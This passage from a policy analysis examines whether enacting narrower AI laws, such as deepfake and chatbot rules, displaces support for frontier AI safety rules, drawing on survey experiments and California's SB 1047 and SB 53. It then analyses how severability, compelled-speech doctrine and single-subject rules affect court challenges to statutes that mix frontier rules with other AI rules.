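The best evidence that a mild measure can reduce support for a strong one comes from climate policy. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments that paired a carbon tax with a "nudge", a cheap policy that steers people without forcing them. The nudge enrolled households in a renewable-energy plan unless they opted out. In the simplest experiment, 201 people decided whether to implement a tax of $40 a ton. Of those offered only the tax, 70% chose it, compared with 55% of those who could also choose the nudge or both policies.

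A repeat with 800 people found smaller drops of about 8 points, which were not statistically significant. The table gives the main comparisons from the later experiments.

| Comparison | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge available, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Green-energy nudge available | 45% | 26% |
| Retirement-savings nudge available | 44% | 44% |
| Online participants decide on the green nudge first | 61% | 43% |
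| Policy-school graduates decide on the green nudge first | 76% | 59% |
| Green nudge first, with a warning that it does little | 70% | 72% |

More than half of the graduates had held a job in which they influenced public policy, so experience didn't stop them from dropping the tax. The warning restored support for the tax and left the nudge about as popular as before. This suggests that people dropped the tax because they overestimated what the nudge could do.

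The retirement nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax because it addressed a different problem. If voters see AI as one problem, a deepfake law could reduce support for frontier rules, as the green nudge reduced support for the tax. If they see deepfakes and catastrophe as separate problems, the law should have almost no effect, and a mild frontier law would be a greater threat to support for stronger rules. A duty to publish a safety framework addresses the same problem as an audit but requires much less of developers, so voters might accept it as a substitute. On this evidence, advocates who support a publication duty as a first step should say plainly how little it does.

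A child-safety law built on parental controls seems likelier to draw attention away from AI developers than one that imposes a duty of care, because it asks families, rather than the company, to manage the risk. *Costly Distractions* (Hagmann, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with 1,800 people on climate change, retirement savings and public health. People who read about policies aimed at individual behaviour, such as awareness campaigns, were more likely to hold individuals responsible for the problem than people who read about systemic policies, such as taxes. They were also more likely to give money to a group that educates individuals than to one seeking systemic reform. The experiments did not cover AI, so they support this point only by analogy.

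Other research shows limits to the climate results. An earlier Japanese study had found that people who ticked off their own energy-saving habits became less willing to support a higher carbon tax. But a single easy action, such as recycling, made no statistically significant difference overall, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) then tested the idea on residents of the eastern and midwestern United States, with 3,182 people in the first of two studies. Some ticked off their habits, some also wrote about how those habits reflected their values, and a control group did neither. Everyone then read about a carbon tax that fell either on individuals or on industry.

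Sparkman and colleagues found that thinking about their habits at home reduced people's support for a tax only when the tax fell on individuals and they hadn't connected the habits to their values. A few rich companies pay for frontier audits, so this source of resistance should be weak. However, voters may respond differently to laws a legislature has already passed than to their own habits.

### Whether one AI worry displaces another

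Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, studied AI directly but tested the reverse effect. They examined whether talk of human extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs, as critics of frontier policy often complain. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophe, others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

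The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, ratings of the impact of those immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such fall.

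A LessWrong essay, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, treats this as an example of a general rule that worries about AI reinforce each other. The experiments give that rule only limited support. In the first experiment, catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, but in the third the increase was smaller and not significant after correction.

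Answers about existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters, which is the more useful result for the pressure-relief claim. People seem to treat them as different problems, so a deepfake law looks more like the retirement nudge than the green one. But participants also thought catastrophe much less likely than immediate harms. If most voters agree, there is little public demand for frontier rules themselves, and their sponsors must rely on worry about other things.

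Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, and one of their groups read only headlines about immediate harms, so another researcher could check whether those headlines lowered concern about catastrophe. The test would be imperfect, because a headline about a harm alarms people, while news of a law may reassure them.

### What Congress does after passing a law

Legislators may behave differently from people answering a survey. Ryan (2018), in *Constructing Congressional Activity*, studied how each chamber of Congress divides its attention among policy areas over time. Using error-correction models, which separate short-term changes from a return to the usual level, Ryan found that passing legislation, even an important bill, promotes further policymaking in the same area. Ryan's explanation is that majorities don't know in advance which bills will win or lose them votes, and they are less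 uncertain about subjects they have dealt with before.

This counts against the simplest version of the pressure-relief claim, that passing a law ends lawmaking on the subject. How much it helps frontier rules depends on what counts as "the same area". A deepfake law might be classed under crime, and a frontier law under commerce or technology. Further lawmaking can also loosen the first law, as it did when the EU returned to the AI Act to delay its high-risk rules.

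Congress has continued to work on AI legislation since May 2025, when it enacted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law on intimate deepfakes. Six weeks later, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. The Senate passed another deepfake bill in January 2026, and members of both parties released several frontier proposals between June and November. Legislators would probably have done less if the 2025 law had satisfied them.

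However, no frontier bill was close to passing in May 2025, so the deepfake law had little momentum to slow. AI systems also became much more capable in the following eighteen months, and a serious accident or an alarming new model could have raised interest in frontier rules more than the deepfake law lowered it. The House's failure to pass the second deepfake bill, the DEFIANCE Act, is weak evidence that the first law satisfied demand, because the House had also let that bill die in 2024, before the first one became law.

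### California in 2024

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the frontier bill. The California Governor's Office announced the veto in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), a press release whose headline did not mention it. The office said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days and called them "the most comprehensive legislative package in the nation". The release lists 18, as does MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*. Half of the 18 dealt with faked or altered images, voices or election material.

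Newsom's signing of other AI bills looks like political cover for his veto of SB 1047. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he mentioned signing more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" to show that California took the subject seriously. He gave other reasons for the veto itself, chiefly that the bill ignored how people used the models. The press passed the message on, with the Washington Examiner's *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (2024) reporting that he announced the veto but "touted other efforts" against the misuse of AI.

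The legislature had already passed SB 1047 along with the other bills, so those bills hadn't used up the time it needed or satisfied legislators enough to stop them voting for it.

It is harder to judge whether the other bills made the veto easier. Newsom had signed 14 of the 18 before the day of the announcement, but he chose the order in which he acted on the bills. He may have felt free to veto SB 1047 because he had signed so many others, or he may have decided on the veto first and then publicised the other bills to soften the reaction. Several of the largest developers opposed SB 1047, so he might have vetoed it even if the legislature had sent him no other AI bills.

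Of the 18, SB 896 was the closest to a substitute for SB 1047. Newsom signed it on the day of the veto, and it required the state's Office of Emergency Services to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure. The California Governor's Office said these included threats that could lead to mass casualties. Such a study places little burden on developers, and it let Newsom say that he was acting on catastrophic risk. Going by the climate experiments, SB 896 probably gave him better political cover than the deepfake laws did.

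### California in 2025

Newsom signed a frontier law, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Two weeks later, on 13 October, he signed bills on age verification, companion chatbots, and suicide and self-harm (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children*, 2025).

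California's frontier law, SB 53, was signed before the chatbot laws, so they can't have reduced the pressure for it. The 18 AI laws from 2024 could have, but they evidently didn't end interest in frontier rules. The strongest version of the claim, that passing other AI laws ends that interest for years, is therefore false in California. The 2024 laws may still have reduced the pressure somewhat, since SB 53 required much less than SB 1047. But Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, had just seen the governor veto SB 1047, which is enough to explain why he asked for less.

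The veto also helped SB 53, because Newsom softened it with promises that the bill's supporters could hold him to. He had asked Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to help design workable safeguards, and had promised to work with the legislature on the subject in its next session. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* reports that Wiener said he was watching the experts' work closely when he introduced SB 53 in February 2025, and that he changed the bill to match their final report more closely after it called for "targeted interventions" in June.

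Those supporters remained active. On the day of the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office published a statement from Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, who said the movement was "just getting started". SB 1047 depended more on a small group of organisations that wanted frontier rules in particular than on a passing public mood. If it had depended on public mood, eighteen other laws might have been enough to end the campaign.

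There is also some evidence that other AI laws can give frontier rules a head start. Under SB 53, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services, which SB 896 had assigned to work on AI threats a year earlier. By September 2024, its staff were already studying risks to the energy system with frontier companies. That work began under a 2023 executive order, so the office might have gained much the same experience without SB 896. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported SB 1047 in the same year that California passed two laws on digital replicas of performers, so attention to its own issue didn't stop it from backing a frontier bill.

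Newsom's pattern of signing many AI bills and vetoing a few extends beyond frontier rules. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) reports that in October 2025 he signed laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography and vetoed a few other bills, including one on employment. He also signed changes to the AI Transparency Act, one of the 18 laws from the year before. So California was adding to its earlier AI laws as well as passing new ones, much as Ryan's study of Congress would suggest.

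Evidence from other states is inconclusive. The Illinois Senate passed its frontier bill in a set of eight AI bills in 2026, so senators evidently had enough time and interest for it alongside the other seven. Nebraska enacted chatbot rules that year without frontier rules, which fits the claim that passing other AI laws reduces pressure for frontier rules, but a committee had removed the frontier text before the chatbot rules became law. Party control and White House opposition could explain the difference between the two states on their own.

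### What would settle it

The polling that campaigners quoted in 2026 can't show whether support for frontier rules fell after other AI laws passed. For example, the 90% support reported for Utah's H.B. 286 was measured only once, and the bill also included protections for children, so the figure doesn't show how many people supported the frontier rules alone. To detect a change, pollsters would need to ask the same question about frontier audits before and after a state passes a chatbot or deepfake law, and in similar states that pass neither.

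A survey experiment would be quicker. Researchers could tell one random group that their state had just passed a child-safety law for chatbots, tell another that it had passed a mild frontier law, and tell a control group about a law on road repairs. All three would then say whether they supported independent audits of frontier developers. If 70% of the control group supported audits, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop in support. They should ask again a few weeks later, because the climate experiments measured only what people felt minutes after considering the nudge.

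Public opinion surveys can't test the other explanations. To test whether other AI bills use up the time available for frontier bills, researchers could check whether frontier bills get fewer hearings in sessions crowded with other AI bills, and whether the number recovers in the next session. The best evidence on political cover would be records showing when a governor decided on a veto. If Newsom's staff were drafting the SB 1047 message before he signed the deepfake bills, those signatures probably didn't cause the veto, though he may still have counted on them to reduce the political damage from it.

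Comparing states where chatbot bills narrowly pass with states where they narrowly fail could provide the most convincing test, since the two groups are probably much alike. Utah's bill, for example, fell three votes short in the state Senate in 2026. Researchers could follow frontier bills in both groups over the next two or three sessions. They would need dozens of close votes, far more than there have been so far, and would have to compare states under similar pressure from the White House.

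## Court challenges to statutes that mix frontier and speech rules

In September 2024 California enacted separate laws on election deepfakes and AI training data, and opponents later sued over both. Governor Newsom vetoed the frontier bill that month. If a single enacted statute had covered all three subjects, a judge who ruled against the deepfake rules would also have had to decide whether the frontier rules could remain in force.

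A court can block frontier rules because of another provision in the same statute, or because the rules themselves compel companies to speak. Passing the rules in a separate bill removes only the first risk.

### From a lawsuit to the rest of the statute

A challenge usually begins with someone the speech rule affects, such as a satirist, a platform or a trade association. Most such cases rest on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. The challenger asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the state from enforcing the rule while the case continues, and must show that it will probably win. If the judge blocks the speech rule, the two sides then argue about severability, which is whether the rest of the statute can stand without it. If the judge decides that the frontier rules depend on the blocked part, the state can't enforce them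 either, perhaps for years before a final judgment.

A rule can be challenged as it applies to the challenger's own conduct, or "on its face", which means as it applies to everyone. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media laws in Florida and Texas, the Supreme Court said that a judge hearing a facial challenge must first work out which activities and businesses the rule covers. The judge must then decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment and weigh them against the rest. The challenger wins only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

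Broad rules are the best protected against facial challenges, which seek to block a whole law. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on children's online privacy and safety, covers any online service that children are likely to use. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, refused to block the whole Code. It refused because NetChoice, which brought the case, had concentrated on companies that publish content and hadn't addressed the ticket sellers, payment apps and ride services that the Code might also cover.

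*Moody* gives a frontier law less protection from facial challenges because the law puts the same duties on a few similar companies. In an earlier appeal in the same case, in 2024, the court let a facial challenge to the Code's risk reports succeed because every covered business had to answer the same questions about harm to children. According to the opinion, in FindLaw's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a state also can't protect a speech provision from a facial challenge by "bundling it with other, separate provisions" that don't involve speech. Adding frontier rules to a deepfake ban would therefore not protect the ban from such a challenge.

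### When the rest of the statute stands

Courts apply a federal severability test to acts of Congress and state law to state statutes. Under the federal test, from *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), a court keeps the valid part of a statute unless it can't operate alone or Congress evidently would not have enacted it alone. The valid part usually survives. In 2020 the Supreme Court cut an unconstitutional exception for government debt collectors out of the federal ban on robocalls and kept the ban. But in 2018 it struck down an entire federal statute on sports betting because it thought Congress would not have wanted the other provisions without the central one.

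California's test has three parts, and the valid text must pass all of them:

- **Grammatical:** a court can delete the invalid words and leave coherent text.
- **Functional:** the remaining provisions can work without the deleted ones.
- **Volitional:** the legislature would have adopted the remainder if it had foreseen the ruling.

For the volitional part of its severability test, the California Supreme Court asks whether legislators would have preferred the valid provisions to no statute at all, even if they would have liked the full statute better.

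The litigation over the Design Code shows that a minor clause can put a whole statute at risk. In 2023 a district judge blocked the entire Code. The Ninth Circuit narrowed that order in 2024, but kept the block on the risk reports and on the provisions grammatically tied to them. One of these gave companies 90 days to fix a violation before the state could sue, but only if they had substantially complied with the risk-report rules. On remand, the district judge blocked the whole Code again, partly because the legislature had passed it only after adding the 90-day period. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in March 2026, because the same amendments had changed several other provisions and NetChoice hadn't shown that the 90-day period was the reason the bill passed. It left the district judge to decide whether the rest of the Code was severable.

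Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* (2026) lists many provisions as enforceable after that decision. The risk reports remained blocked, as did limits on manipulative design and on some uses of children's data, which the court found too vague. Holland & Knight (2026) warned that the rest might stay unenforced if NetChoice renewed its challenge, because California had agreed to a temporary stay last time. The Code faced years of uncertainty even though the legislature had passed it unanimously in 2022.

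The argument about the 90-day period matters for packages because it used the bill's bargaining history as evidence. In the three-bloc example, blocs A and B pass audits and child-safety duties together. If a court then strikes down the child-safety duties, only the audits remain, and B and C would have voted against audits alone. A judge who gave weight to the vote trade would conclude that the legislature preferred no law to one with only audits, and would strike down the audits too. Any package that passes only because of a vote trade has this weakness.

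Judges rarely know what legislators privately wanted, so they rely on the text, the stated purpose and the legislative record. The argument also fails if the child-safety groups want audits for their own sake, as their letter of September 2026 suggests. Still, a sponsor who boasts that parents' groups got the frontier rules passed may help a future challenger.

### Deepfake bans and reports on content

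Courts have ruled against political deepfake laws. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos of politicians, challenged a California law that let people sue over deceptive AI-altered election material. About two weeks after Newsom signed it in September 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of it, leaving only a labelling rule for audio messages. He struck the law down in August 2025. He also ruled against a companion law that made platforms remove or label such material, on the separate ground that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

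A ban on sexual deepfakes made without consent would probably fare better in court, because it protects private people from a specific injury and restricts little political debate. Legislators who want to combine deepfake rules with frontier rules in one bill would take less legal risk by covering sexual deepfakes than by covering election deepfakes.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* is closer to frontier laws because it concerned required reports. A California law made social media companies tell the state how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and other categories of content. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that the reporting requirements were probably unconstitutional and sent the severability question back to the district court. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the judges suggested a state could make companies disclose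 their existing content policies. California had gone further by making them take positions on politically charged topics. The state settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed requirements.

### Are frontier duties compelled speech?

When the government makes a company publish information, it regulates the company's speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three standards that a court may apply.

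Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few rules survive. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech and requires the rule to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The mildest standard comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertisements. It allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome. Judges disagree about how far this standard extends, and some would confine it to preventing deception.

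In the most closely watched AI case, *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI is challenging AB 2013, the California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026, criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He treated the summaries as commercial speech, probably because buyers could use them to compare models, but applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* standard. He wrote that xAI might have "a distinct possibility" of winning later.

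The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By 28 November the court had not ruled, and the duty to publish was still in force. The court is deciding only whether to block the law temporarily, but a broad opinion could affect many other disclosure laws.

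No lawsuit against SB 53 was known by early December. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes how an xAI win on broad grounds could indirectly threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had joined a brief against xAI, thought the chance of that was "probably pretty low". The federal task force on state AI laws could also bring its own case.

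xAI has complied with SB 53 by publishing a short framework while fighting AB 2013. This suggests that it finds a general description of its safety practices less costly than details of its data, which it says could help rivals. A stricter frontier duty might provoke a lawsuit that SB 53 did not. Illinois delayed its audits until 2028, so the companies have had little reason to test them in court yet.

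On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which may be more relevant to frontier laws than any AI case so far. The case concerned two California climate laws. One makes large companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, and later from their suppliers and customers. The other makes companies publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

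A divided Ninth Circuit panel allowed California to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The panel treated these reports as factual commercial speech and cited studies finding that such reporting cuts emissions by about 7% to 8%. It found the reports on suppliers' and customers' emissions probably unconstitutional because they concerned other people's conduct. The climate-risk reports were probably unconstitutional too, because they required predictions about an uncertain future and value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

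Frontier laws contain duties of both kinds. The table sets out what each side could say about them.

| Frontier duty | A challenger's best argument | The state's best argument |
|---|---|---|
| Report a safety incident | Speech to the government alone can still be compelled speech | The report states facts about the company's own operations |
| Publish a safety framework | The company must discuss dangers whose existence people dispute | The company writes its own policy and the state only asks to see it |
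| Publish a risk assessment | Courts blocked reports on climate risk and on risks to children | The risk comes from the company's own product |
| Summarise risks from models used internally | The company isn't selling these models, so the speech is hardly commercial | The company controls the models, unlike its suppliers' emissions |
| Hire an auditor and open the records | Publishing the auditor's findings may be compelled speech | The duty mostly concerns conduct |

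The risk assessments are the easiest part to challenge because they require a company to predict events that have never happened. A challenger could quote the "purely speculative" line from the leaked draft of the December 2025 order to show that the subject is controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have rejected warnings about cancer from the weedkiller glyphosate and the food chemical acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the danger. Researchers disagree at least as much about the danger of losing control of AI.

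Frontier assessments differ from the reports that courts have blocked. The Design Code required businesses to identify online material that might harm children and to reduce children's exposure to it. The Ninth Circuit compared this to making companies censors for the state, but added that requiring businesses to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" from their services might be acceptable. Tests can largely settle whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, and companies can report the answer without giving an opinion about anyone's speech. A legislature could strengthen its position by asking companies for test results and the safeguards they have used, instead of their general views on how dangerous AI is.

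Some free-speech advocates support disclosure. The Knight Institute, a centre devoted to the First Amendment, argues in its brief *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency laws can help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. Another brief in the case, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), argues that commercial speech includes more than offers to sell. Frontier laws need that broader definition because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who are not the developer's customers.

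A company could also object to rules that don't require it to publish anything. In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over its algorithmic discrimination law, claiming that limits on how developers design AI systems restrict speech, according to Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026). If courts accepted that claim broadly, a duty to train a model not to explain how to make weapons might also need First Amendment review.

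Severability can matter even when a law covers a single subject. In *Sanchez*, the district court must now decide whether the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit just approved can stand without the suppliers' and customers' emissions. If they can't, California could lose the approved reports too. SB 53 could face the same problem if a court struck down its risk assessments and the other duties depended on them.

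### One statute, drafted badly and well

Suppose a state passes an AI Safety and Elections Act. Title 1 makes frontier developers publish frameworks, report incidents and hire auditors. Title 2 bans deceptive AI-made videos of candidates before an election. Title 3 contains definitions and enforcement rules for both. A satirist sues, and a judge blocks Title 2 for the reasons Judge Mendez gave in *Kohls*. Whether Title 1 stays in force then depends largely on how the drafters wrote Title 3.

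| Part of the act | Version that endangers Title 1 | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Who the act covers | Any company whose AI makes or spreads political media | A separate test for each title, based on computing power for Title 1 |
| Plans | One sentence requires a plan for "catastrophic risks and deceptive media" | Each duty has its own section |
| Time to fix violations | Available only to companies that comply with Title 2 | Separate rules for each title |
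| Penalties | Calculated from the number of deceptive videos | A separate fine for each Title 1 violation |
| Stated purpose | To protect elections from AI | A purpose for each title |

The definition of who the act covers can expose the whole act to strict scrutiny, even before a court considers severability. The Ninth Circuit's 2026 opinion lists district courts that applied strict scrutiny to laws because their definitions singled out social media or certain kinds of speech. The Ninth Circuit declined to do so for the Design Code as a whole, largely because a service can be covered simply for having many young users. If Title 3 defined covered companies by the political media they spread, a developer could argue that strict scrutiny should apply to Title 1 too. A shared threshold based on computing power, like the one in Utah's H.B. 286, would avoid this problem.

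In the badly drafted version, the plan requirement might pass the grammatical part of California's test, since a judge could delete "and deceptive media". The penalty would probably fail the functional part because, without Title 2, there would be no videos to count. The stated purpose would make the volitional part harder to pass, because a court could conclude that legislators wanted an election law and added the rest to it. In the better version, Title 1 reads and works like a separate statute.

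Sponsors usually add a severability clause, which says that the rest of the act should stand if a court strikes down any part. In California the clause creates a presumption in favour of severing, but it doesn't bind the court, and a statute without one can still be severable. A standard clause can't replace a missing penalty, repair a sentence left incomplete, or save a frontier duty that is itself unconstitutional. A more useful clause would state that the legislature would have enacted Title 1 alone, and would name a replacement penalty in case a court strikes down the shared one.

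Suppose, for illustration, that a court has a 60% chance of blocking Title 2 and, if it does, a 10% chance of refusing to sever Title 1 and blocking it too. Combining the two titles then adds a 6% risk that the frontier rules are blocked. If poor drafting raises the chance of non-severance to 40%, the added risk is 24%. Good drafting can therefore remove most of the legal risk of combining the subjects, which makes it more manageable than the political risk.

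Frontier advocates may want a preemption clause to be inseverable from the federal duties that replace state law. Suppose Congress enacts federal frontier duties and preempts the state ones, and a court then strikes down the federal duties as compelled speech. If the preemption clause survives, neither level of government has frontier rules in force. Congress can prevent this by providing that preemption ends whenever a court blocks the federal duties. Without such a provision, states would have to persuade a court that Congress would not have enacted preemption alone. In this case, evidence that Congress traded preemption for the duties would help restore the states' frontier rules.

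### Single-subject rules

State courts can also strike down a package for its breadth under a single-subject rule, and many state constitutions require a bill's title to describe its contents. According to *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (Gilbert, 2006), single-subject rules were traditionally meant to prevent vote trading, keep unpopular provisions off popular bills, and let the public and legislators see what a bill does.

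Nobody has found a good definition of "subject" for the single-subject rule. Gilbert quotes a California judge who observed that almost any two measures share a subject if you describe it abstractly enough. A lenient court would probably accept "artificial intelligence" as the subject of a bill on catastrophic risk and chatbots, but a strict court might see two subjects, weapons and children's mental health. Courts sometimes strike down important laws under the rule. In 1999 the Illinois Supreme Court invalidated the Safe Neighborhoods Law, a broad statute on gangs, drugs and other problems, and dismissed a gunrunning charge brought under it.

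Gilbert argues that courts should accept vote trades but stop riders, which he defines more narrowly than usual as provisions that lack majority support even after all the bargaining. Under his proposed test, a judge would divide the statute into functionally related parts and ask whether each part would win a separate vote if every legislator kept the promises made in the bargain. If any part would lose, the statute breaks the rule.

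The package of audits and child-safety duties in the three-bloc example would pass this test because A and B have promised to support each other's measure, so each part would get two blocs' votes. A frontier clause that a committee chair slipped into a popular bill against the wishes of most members would fail. Under the test, a vote trade is a reason to uphold the statute, but in a severability dispute it is a reason to strike down more of it. A sponsor might therefore need to show that there was a bargain to satisfy Gilbert's test, and later argue in a severability dispute that the bargain didn't matter.

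Gilbert concedes that judges would have to guess how legislators would have voted. He also thinks that splitting a compromise into several bills can make it harder for the public to see who gave up what. The eight AI bills that passed the Illinois Senate in 2026 illustrate this concern, because no single bill shows whether support for it depended on another bill.

Courts can strike down one provision of a mixed bill without voiding the rest, as a recent Minnesota case shows. In the final minutes of its 2024 session, the legislature passed an omnibus act of more than 1,400 pages that covered taxes, transport, health care, firearms and much else. A gun owners' group challenged the act's ban on binary triggers, which fire a gun once when pulled and again when released. In August 2025 a district judge struck down the ban under the single-subject rule but left the rest of the act in place.

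That approach protects most of a package, but a court may still strike down a provision whose opponents care enough to sue, as happened with the gun ban. In a mixed AI statute, the frontier rules could face such a challenge because they bind a few companies that can easily afford a lawsuit. If those companies persuaded a court that the frontier rules were the extra subject, the court would strike down those rules and leave the child-safety rules in force.

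Connecticut has no single-subject rule, so its mixed AI law doesn't show how a similar bill would fare in a state whose courts enforce such a rule strictly. Legislators can avoid a single-subject challenge by passing separate bills or a narrower package. A court is more likely to accept a bill that combines frontier rules with other AI rules than one that combines them with farm-data provisions like those Nebraska joined to its chatbot law.

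The US Constitution has no single-subject rule for Congress. The House and Senate limit unrelated amendments, but members can waive those limits, and courts don't normally enforce them. A court could not strike down a federal frontier rule merely because Congress passed it in a defence or spending bill. A developer challenging the rule would have to show that it was unconstitutional, or that it could not stand without an unconstitutional provision elsewhere in the bill.
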